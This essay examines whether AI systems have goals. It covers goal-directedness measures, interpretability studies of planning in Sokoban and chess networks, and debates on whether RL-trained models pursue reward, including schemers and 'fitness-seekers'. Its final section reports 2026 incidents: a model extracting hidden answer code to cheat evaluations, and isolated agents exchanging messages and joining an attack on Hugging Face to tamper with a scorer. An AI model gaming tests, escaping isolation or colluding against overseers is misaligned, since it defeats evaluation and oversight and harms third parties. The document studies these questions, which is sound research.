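Rajcic and Søgaard think that attempts to measure goal-directedness are mistaken, because no such measure can be objective. They point out that a goal can be specified at many levels of detail, and they describe cases in which behaviour can't reveal a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than one that wanders at random. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MEG gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome in question. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

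A defender of the measure can accept this, because MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence that behaviour provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse's behaviour in a maze without cheese provides no such evidence, and the obvious remedy is to test the mouse in a maze with cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that comparing what a system does with what it is capable of doing, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in theory deal with such cases.

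Their objection about several agents is more serious in practice. If two mice in the maze are competing for the same piece of cheese and one turns away, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, because its best move depends on the answer. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's policy, and the calculations grow exponentially. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method only on small grids with one agent, and say it may be intractable in larger settings. But a quantity can exist even if it is too hard to compute. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this too, but suggest that the failure may instead point to an inadequate model.

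They don't expect looking inside the system to solve the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many forms inside a network that there is no single pattern to find. This is weak evidence about larger systems. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so, like the loan tree, they had no obvious need for a goal in the internal sense. The experiment also tested only whether a classifier could recognise a task from raw weights.

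Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research suggesting that mouse brains track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If so, a system could reliably reach an outcome, and adapt along the way, without having a goal in the internal sense.

The objection about levels of detail is the hardest to answer in full, but experiments can partly answer it. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two goals, "collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level", that had fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. Other changes could separate other pairs of goals. Some pair will always remain unseparated, but an observer may not need to separate them all. For example, someone who wants to know whether a robot will knock over the furniture on its way to the cheese doesn't need to know whether it wants this cheese or any cheese.

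Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They object to treating a score as a property of the system alone. For example, anyone who uses the same grid, the same two moves and the same utility function will get 3 bits for the tree, but adding a wall changes the score. Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers stop measuring goals and instead watch how AI agents behave in realistic simulations with other agents. That also requires someone to choose the situations in advance, and they acknowledge that a simulation based on how people use AI agents today may not match how people use them later.

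## What inspection of trained networks has found

On an open grid, an observer can't tell a planner from the one-question tree by behaviour alone, but anyone who could read both would easily see the difference. A network's weights are hard to read because they are a long list of unlabelled numbers, so researchers often study its activations instead, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes a particular input. If some of these activations represent an outcome and the network uses them to choose its actions, it has a goal in the internal sense.

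### Reading a quantity and changing it

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the location of a maze's exit from the activations, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

A probe's success in reading information from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that information. Suppose a small network follows the same policy as the grid-world tree, going right in the left column and down in the right. It receives both coordinates, so a probe on its early activations could probably read off y, although y never affects the move. A probe can also compute something the network doesn't represent, such as the second move. From the top left cell this policy always goes right and then down, so a probe could learn to predict the second move from the coordinates. Researchers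 therefore usually train a comparison probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network. Only the difference in accuracy counts as evidence that training put the information there.

To test whether the network uses a quantity, researchers change the activations and see whether the action changes to match. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, credit Kenneth Li and colleagues for arguing that a probe needs support from this kind of test. In the small network, overwriting x would turn "right" into "down", but overwriting y would change nothing. The new action has to be the predicted one, because a large enough change to the activations can make a network act almost at random.

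### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network called a DRC on this game. It runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. It had no built-in search algorithm or model of the rules, yet it rivalled systems with built-in planning. Six extra steps of processing before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Guez and colleagues concluded that the network plans, but their evidence came only from its behaviour, and a network that follows learned rules without planning might also benefit from extra time.

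In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of such a network. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than comparison probes trained on the raw observation. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels a longer route that worked replaced an obvious but blocked one.

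Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. For each of the two probes, they built 200 levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally chose the short one. They added the pattern that the probe classifies as "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the matching direction to the activations at the start of the long route. When they edited the plan for the agent's own path, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random patterns. When they edited the plan for a box's path, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

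Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on much harder levels. The table gives each probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect) and how often an edit produced the intended action. Edits often failed when the intended action would have pushed a box into a dead end, so the best case counts an edit as successful if any of several alternatives worked.

| Quantity | F1 score of the probe | Edits that worked (%) | Best case (%) |
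|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The edits strongly support the idea that the network has a plan made of box movements. They give little support for the idea that it decides which box to move next and then acts on that decision, though the first column alone might suggest this. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it, unlike the tree that pushes against a wall forever.

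The agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, although each step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six steps of processing without penalty at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently produced a policy that gives up a little reward for more time to plan.

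### Is the planning a search?

A lookup table could contain a complete list of moves for every level, so a stored plan need not be the result of a search. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore looked separately for signs that the network compares plans, and in 2024 they found only limited ones. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and the network's thinking time didn't match the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They reported, with low confidence, that the network does no explicit search.

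The next year, several of the same researchers examined the weights and came to a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) sorted the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the grid, and found that 59 store parts of the plan. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

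Planning begins with short path segments next to the boxes and targets. On each pass, the weights extend a segment in the same direction, or turn it if the way ahead is blocked. Walls add negative numbers that spread back along a segment and erase it, which leaves room for another. When a box has two competing routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. In a test level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon shut off the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the routes, both stayed active.

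Taufeeque and colleagues have good reason to call this network a mesa-optimiser, although it compares fragments of plans, and does so while extending them instead of in a separate scoring step. The case that the network has a goal in the internal sense is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what counts as search. The network represents where the targets are, builds routes that end there, and takes its moves from those routes.

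The Sokoban network's goal differs slightly from its reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a plan's length. The network usually prefers the shorter route only because it connects to the target first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network can learn to pursue most of what its objective rewards without representing the whole objective.

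The network's design and training also favoured planning. The network applies the same weights to every square, which suits a game on a grid, and it can repeat a step many times. It trained on 900,000 levels, so the result fits the prediction that varied tasks favour search. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other training runs. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

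### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a trained network with a programmed search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied how the network picks a move in a single pass. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square at a time.

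The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, changing its activations for h4 should affect that choice. To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, in a way that strongly affected the network's choice, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. Copying the activations for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

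The network also has a component that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. It does this through one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on an untrained copy.

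Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy there was low. Results varied a good deal between kinds of puzzle. The component Jenner's team had identified mattered most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece has just landed, and much less in other positions. The network may therefore have several specialised mechanisms instead of one general method for looking ahead.

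These results are also limited as evidence about rewards, because the network was trained to imitate a planner rather than to win games. It learned to match the moves that an earlier version of Leela had favoured after a programmed search, and look-ahead helps with that task.

### A solution found and then dropped

A network can also compute a good plan and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off Leela's top-ranked move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

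The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles where the network dropped the solution. A probe could decode the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87% of the dropped solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

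Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the objective doesn't explain the mistakes. The positions were probably too unusual to have come up in training, where caution generally works.

Leela's network has a second output, which estimates who will win. Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the position after the right move and to the position after the move the network chose. The estimate was better for the right move in 97% of the puzzles, so a planner that compared moves by this estimate would have solved nearly all of them. The network can look ahead and estimate who will win, but its choice of move doesn't always follow from either ability. Even after finding a planning mechanism in a network, one has to know what else influences the output to predict what the network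 will do.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Other networks combine many narrow rules to solve problems that seem to need a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which components affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

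Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Several such rules together can produce an answer that no single rule gives. For example, if one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to types of rule like these. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and found that it was already the main source of correct answers early in training.

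The rules resemble the questions in a decision tree, except that many of them apply at once and the model adds up their effects. A model could work this way without representing an outcome or comparing actions. But the prompts called for an immediate answer, with no written working, and simple arithmetic requires little planning. The finding shows that impressive results don't imply a general method, but it leaves open whether the same model would handle a long task with rules alone.

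### A board inside an Othello network

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to continue written records of Othello games. In Othello, each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the model was never given a board or the rules, yet it reliably produced legal moves, and probes showed that it tracks the state of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as an internal model of the game.

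A trained network can contain both narrow rules and an internal model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits decision trees to individual neurons to describe when they are active. Many neurons follow compact rules that match the mechanics of the game, and intervening on them changes the model's moves predictably. Other parts of the computation are spread over many units and don't reduce to such rules. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics".

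The model's representation of the board is still not a goal. It describes the current position, and the training objective rewarded predicting the next move, whether or not that move helped anyone win. The Sokoban network's representation, by contrast, includes future movements that end at a target, and the agent carries them out.

### Fitting a line while reading a prompt

Another candidate for a learned optimiser is the mechanism that lets transformers pick up a pattern from examples in their input. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that this mechanism is a form of gradient descent run inside the network.

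Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3 whose partner is missing. One could fit a line $y = wx$ by starting at $w = 0$ and adjusting $w$ in small steps to reduce the squared error on the two examples. After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i x.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, this gives 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. The next two steps give 4.5 and 5.25, and the predictions approach the right answer, 6. The formula adds up the example answers, each weighted by its input times the new input. Attention layers are the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. A simplified attention layer can compute this kind of weighted sum, so one such layer can carry out one step of gradient descent.

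The 2022 paper presents evidence that training leads transformers to work this way, which doesn't follow from showing that they could. In the comments on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, one participant still considered the idea closer to an initial hypothesis than a finding. Another cited a probe that could partly recover the fitted line from a model's activations. The probe did better in later layers, as one would expect if the model improves its estimate step by step.

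Johannes von Oswald and colleagues developed the idea in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) object that fitting a line to data in the prompt isn't agentic behaviour. This seems right if the question is about goals, because the internal procedure adjusts $w$ to reduce an error over numbers the model has already received and ignores what happens after the model answers. Suppose such a model predicts tomorrow's price of a share, and traders act on its forecasts. The line-fitting procedure would give the same forecast whether or not anyone read it, whereas a planner that wanted accurate forecasts might choose one that traders would make come true by acting on it.

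One could still call the procedure a mesa-optimiser, since it reduces an error defined inside the model. In that case, a mesa-optimiser needn't have a goal in the internal sense used here, because the fitted line isn't an outcome and the procedure doesn't choose actions to bring one about. A larger system might use the same fitting ability to estimate the results of its actions. Whether that system had a goal would depend on what it did with the estimates.

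### When researchers find no plan

These methods are better at finding plans than at ruling them out. A probe tests only for the one quantity a researcher chose, and it can miss that quantity if the network stores it in a form the probe can't read. In the Sokoban network, for example, probes failed to find any comparison between plans, but a closer look at the weights of the same kind of network then revealed one. Jenner and colleagues restricted their chess study to puzzles that the network solves, partly because they wouldn't have known which line of moves to look for in the others.

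Positive findings often cover only the inputs that someone tested. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces how Othello-GPT works out part of the board in particular positions, and it claims "no universal understanding" of the model. Similarly, an explanation that accounts for 96% of a language model's performance on short sums does not show what the same neurons do in a conversation.

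A reader can check every part of the grid-world tree, but nobody can yet do this for the Sokoban network, even though it has only about 1.3 million parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their description of it is the most detailed of any network of its complexity, but they could not say what 21 of its 96 channels do.

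## Whether large models trained on rewards pursue the reward

The Sokoban network plans routes to the targets but ignores the small penalty for each step, so its goal is close to its reward but does not match it. The same mismatch could arise in large language models. Developers first train them to predict human text (pretraining), then train many of them further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. If a model trained this way has a goal, the goal might be to write working code, to pass the tests, or to get a high score by any means.

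### Can a policy aim at a reward it never receives?

Mikulik argues in *Utility ≠ Reward* that the reward function can't be a policy's objective, because "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". In standard reinforcement learning, the training software uses the reward between actions to adjust the policy, but the policy doesn't use it to choose an action. At best, Mikulik argues, the policy pursues an accurate representation of the reward.

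The grid-world tree fits this description. It takes the coordinates as input, and only the training software receives the reward. If someone removed the reward from the grid after training, the tree would make the same moves.

But pursuing something doesn't require direct access to it. A student in an exam can't see the marks while writing, but one who knows how the examiner marks can still write for marks, perhaps by leaving out an original argument that the examiner might not follow. This takes only some idea of what marks are and what earns them. Mikulik's "at best" allows for this. He shows that a policy can pursue the reward only through a representation of it, which may be wrong, but he doesn't show that policies lack such representations.

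Some programs have a goal by design. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action is likely to lead and another of the expected reward in each state. It adds up the expected reward for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. R-Max therefore has a goal in the internal sense, and that goal is its reward, or at least its estimate of the reward.

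The grid-world tree has no room for such tables. It can only compare x with 1, so it can't represent being scored. A large language model's pretraining text probably includes descriptions of exams, software tests and reinforcement learning, and its instructions may mention how someone will check its work. The model could infer what earns a high score without receiving the score as an input. The access argument therefore rules out the reward as the tree's goal but not as the language model's.

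### What a reward does in training

Turner (2022) goes further than Mikulik in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations rather than describing a goal, and that whatever the agent comes to care about results from that process.

Policy gradient methods, a common family of training procedures, show what he means. For each action, the training software computes the return $G_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. In the simplest version, it then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ by

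$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and the last factor is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in the situation $s_t$. Suppose a cleaning robot picks up a piece of litter with probability 0.5, and a single weight sets this probability through the usual logistic formula. If the robot picks up the litter, the return is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, then the probability rises to about 0.512. The reward is only a multiplier in this calculation. The update strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up the litter, which might be a habit of recognising litter and reaching for it. An action that the robot never takes can't earn a reward, so training never strengthens it directly.

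Turner imagines a person training such a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, and the robot eventually working out what the button does. He sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about the button. If it cares about tidying up, it also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press the button instead of tidying up. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

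Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if, when it can either get the reward or complete the task but not both, it reliably chooses the reward. Such an agent has reward as a goal in the behavioural sense, and Turner says it need not represent reward or search for it.

The word "reliably" matters because even a tree could pass the test in one grid. Suppose a faulty sensor in the top left cell registers a reward of 2 for every action there, and an agent that enters the cell stays. The best tree then goes left from the right column and up in the left column, which takes it to the faulty sensor instead of the intended cell. If someone moves the sensor, the tree still goes to the top left, whereas a model that understood how its score was produced could look for the sensor in its new place.

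Turner also discusses proofs that some algorithms always end with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, works backwards from rewards to the states that lead to them. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the resulting policy would set off for it from anywhere. Turner replies that real agents can't meet the proofs' requirement to try every action, because they would soon destroy themselves. Even where the proofs apply, they don't show that the policy pursues reward as such, since the one-question tree is optimal too.

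A note added in 2023 restricts Turner's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't give the agent a separate model of its environment to plan with, so the argument doesn't cover R-Max. He also says that he hasn't analysed what happens when a developer applies reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. This gap is serious because a pretrained model can produce thoughts about tests and scores before it earns its first reward, and training can strengthen these like any others. Turner also allows that training on varied tasks might favour such thoughts. Thinking about what would score well can help with both mazes and sonnets, whereas knowing how to get out of a maze helps only with mazes.

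### Selection for whatever scores best

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano defended the view that training would produce models that aim for reward. He argued that a model that understands its situation well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, because rewards rarely match the task perfectly. Suppose one model always tries to solve the programming problem and passes the tests 80% of the time. Another solves the problem when it can and otherwise writes code meant only to pass the tests, and it passes 90% of the time. If training compares only their scores, it will select the second model.

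Turner's main answer, apart from the example of evolution, is that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches the exit of a maze, selection can't favour agents that want the reward over agents that want the exit. That's correct only if the two always occur together during training. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that when the reward comes from human ratings, it may always differ slightly from the things that usually accompany it, so a model could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

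Steven Byrnes replied that other pressures in training, such as penalties on large weights, could still favour the model that scores slightly lower. He also thought that a capable model that already cared about the task might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Jacob Cannell doubted this, since an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and a sensible planner would then seek it. Cannell's argument is convincing for an agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward, as R-Max does, but less so for one that ranks them by something else it has learned to value.

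The behavioural selection model is an informal theory from late 2025. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by its author, describes it as a way to work out which patterns of thought lead to actions that get those same patterns selected. There are three prominent candidates, and all three can do equally well in training.

| Kind of model | What it aims for | What it does in training | What it might do afterwards |
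|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | A high score, or being the version that developers keep | Passes the tests, cheating if that works | Secures the score in new ways |
| Schemer | A long-term aim that requires getting through training | The same | Takes power when it can |
| Kludge | Many narrower things that went with a high score, such as pleasing the user | The same | Continues its old habits, even where they don't fit |

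Carlsmith uses the term "training-gamer" for models that deliberately do what training rewards. A terminal training-gamer (the fitness-seeker in the table) wants the score for its own sake, and an instrumental one (the schemer) wants it for some further purpose.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives reasons why training might favour the fitness-seeker. Wanting a high score is a single aim that works for every task, while a kludge needs many separate drives. A schemer also has a single aim, but it has to keep checking whether scoring well still serves that aim. If the answer is always yes during training, the checking never improves the score, and training might gradually remove it. This argument has the same weakness as the earlier one that training favours compact solutions, because nobody knows how strongly training favours this kind of simplicity.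 The essay calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. It also notes that developers can reduce the pressure towards fitness-seeking by telling a model during training that exploiting a flawed test is allowed. A model that wants to follow instructions can then score as well as one that wants the score.

Saying that a model "wants the reward" can mean several things. One model might want a high reward for the whole episode, another might want a high return on its current action, and a third might want to be the version that developers release, even if it gets less reward as a result. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action has the same return and the first two models would behave identically.

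Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" to detect some of these models. The developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should do so, even if the developers then decide not to release it. A model that wants to be released, or a schemer, would hold back, and so might a reward-seeker that didn't believe the offer. Holding back is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't seek reward.

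Training can select only what a model's form allows. No tree with one question is a fitness-seeker, so however long training runs, the best it can find is a good fixed rule. A large language model's form may allow all three kinds in the table, so its score alone doesn't show which kind it is. The behavioural selection model also leaves out how a model's aims might change as it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other models after release. Its author thinks that reflection might be the dominant influence.

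### Goals that come from a history of rewards

Drawing on the philosophy of mind, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents with goals, while systems trained by supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, are not. In his view, a system is an agent if it learned to give its outputs because of what they lead to. The learning process must be sensitive to how outputs change later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a series of steps.

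Q-learning meets this condition. After each action it corrects its estimate by the temporal difference error,

$$R + \gamma \, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s, a)$ is the current estimate for the action just taken, and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose an agent that can see its coordinates has learned that the rewarded cell of the grid is worth 100, and all its other estimates are still zero. When it goes down from the top right cell, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 0 = 99. Once that estimate has risen to 99, going right from the top left gives an error of 98.01. Going right earns nothing there, but it gets credit for leading somewhere useful.

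An image classifier doesn't learn anything of this kind, because the label it gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't either, although researchers study that problem as part of reinforcement learning. Its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin says such systems are generally not agents.

His account has the odd consequence that two identical decision trees can differ in whether they are agents. Suppose Q-learning produces the one-question tree, and supervised learning produces the same tree by copying examples of the right moves. Only the first is an agent, although no test of their behaviour or inspection of their parts could distinguish them. Butlin accepts this kind of result because he thinks agency depends on a system's history. For the same reason, he counts a frozen policy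 as an agent, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally don't. VIPER is harder to classify because it copies a network, but its choice of training examples depends partly on what the tree's own moves lead to.

If Butlin is right, the tree trained on rewards has a goal, which is to get more reward. But by "goal" he means a standard for judging a system's actions, and he says his account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind or acting in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. His sense of "goal" is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call a system's purpose than to the internal or behavioural sense. With a wall below the top right cell, both trees get stuck. Butlin can say that the tree trained on rewards is failing at its goal and that the other tree has none, but this doesn't help predict what either will do.

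Butlin's distinction separates two stages of language model training. During pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect what text it receives next, so he doesn't count a model with only this training as an agent. A model that then learns from rewards over many steps would seem to qualify. That would make greater reward its goal in Butlin's sense, but leave open whether it tries to get reward when getting the reward and doing the task require different actions.

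### What models did in 2026

By 2026, models were cheating on tests often enough to disrupt the measurement of what they can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted such attempts.

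| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The first measures how good the model is at doing the tasks as intended, and the last measures how good it is at passing them. The wide gap between these two suggests that, on some tasks, "it tries to pass" predicts the model's behaviour better than "it tries to do what the task asks".

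A much larger case followed in July, when OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents have to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do properly because of flaws in the test.

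The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* follows OpenAI's earlier account in describing the agents as breaking in to steal solutions. After examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the required data without doing the tasks, but a paper they had read about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, and the agents could have passed with the data they had.

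The agents had no direct access to the scorer. They formed a wrong idea of it and acted on that idea for days, so their behaviour followed their beliefs about the scorer instead of the scorer itself. It is hard to explain this much effort to satisfy an imaginary check unless the agents represented what would earn a pass and used that to choose their actions. If so, they had a goal in the internal sense, even without access to the score.

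It is less clear that each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse, but some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared infrastructure. At least one agent declined to take part and called the plan malicious, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation*.

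The impossible tasks also do not show that the agents were reward optimisers by Turner's definition. Showing that would require a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, and an agent with an impossible task could not do the second. The evidence about motives is further limited because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what produces its actions, and because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

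Even if "it wants to pass the test" describes these models well, the goal may not come from the rewards they received in training. People write a great deal about cheating in exams and exploiting loopholes, so a model could have learned it in pretraining. The instructions for a test also give a model something to achieve, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat. In the July incident, shared software also gave the agents a way to find one another. Reinforcement learning remains a plausible cause. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If this raised their scores, training would have reinforced the behavior.

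The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. To isolate the effect of rewards, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on different rewards, then give all the copies the same tasks, instructions and software.
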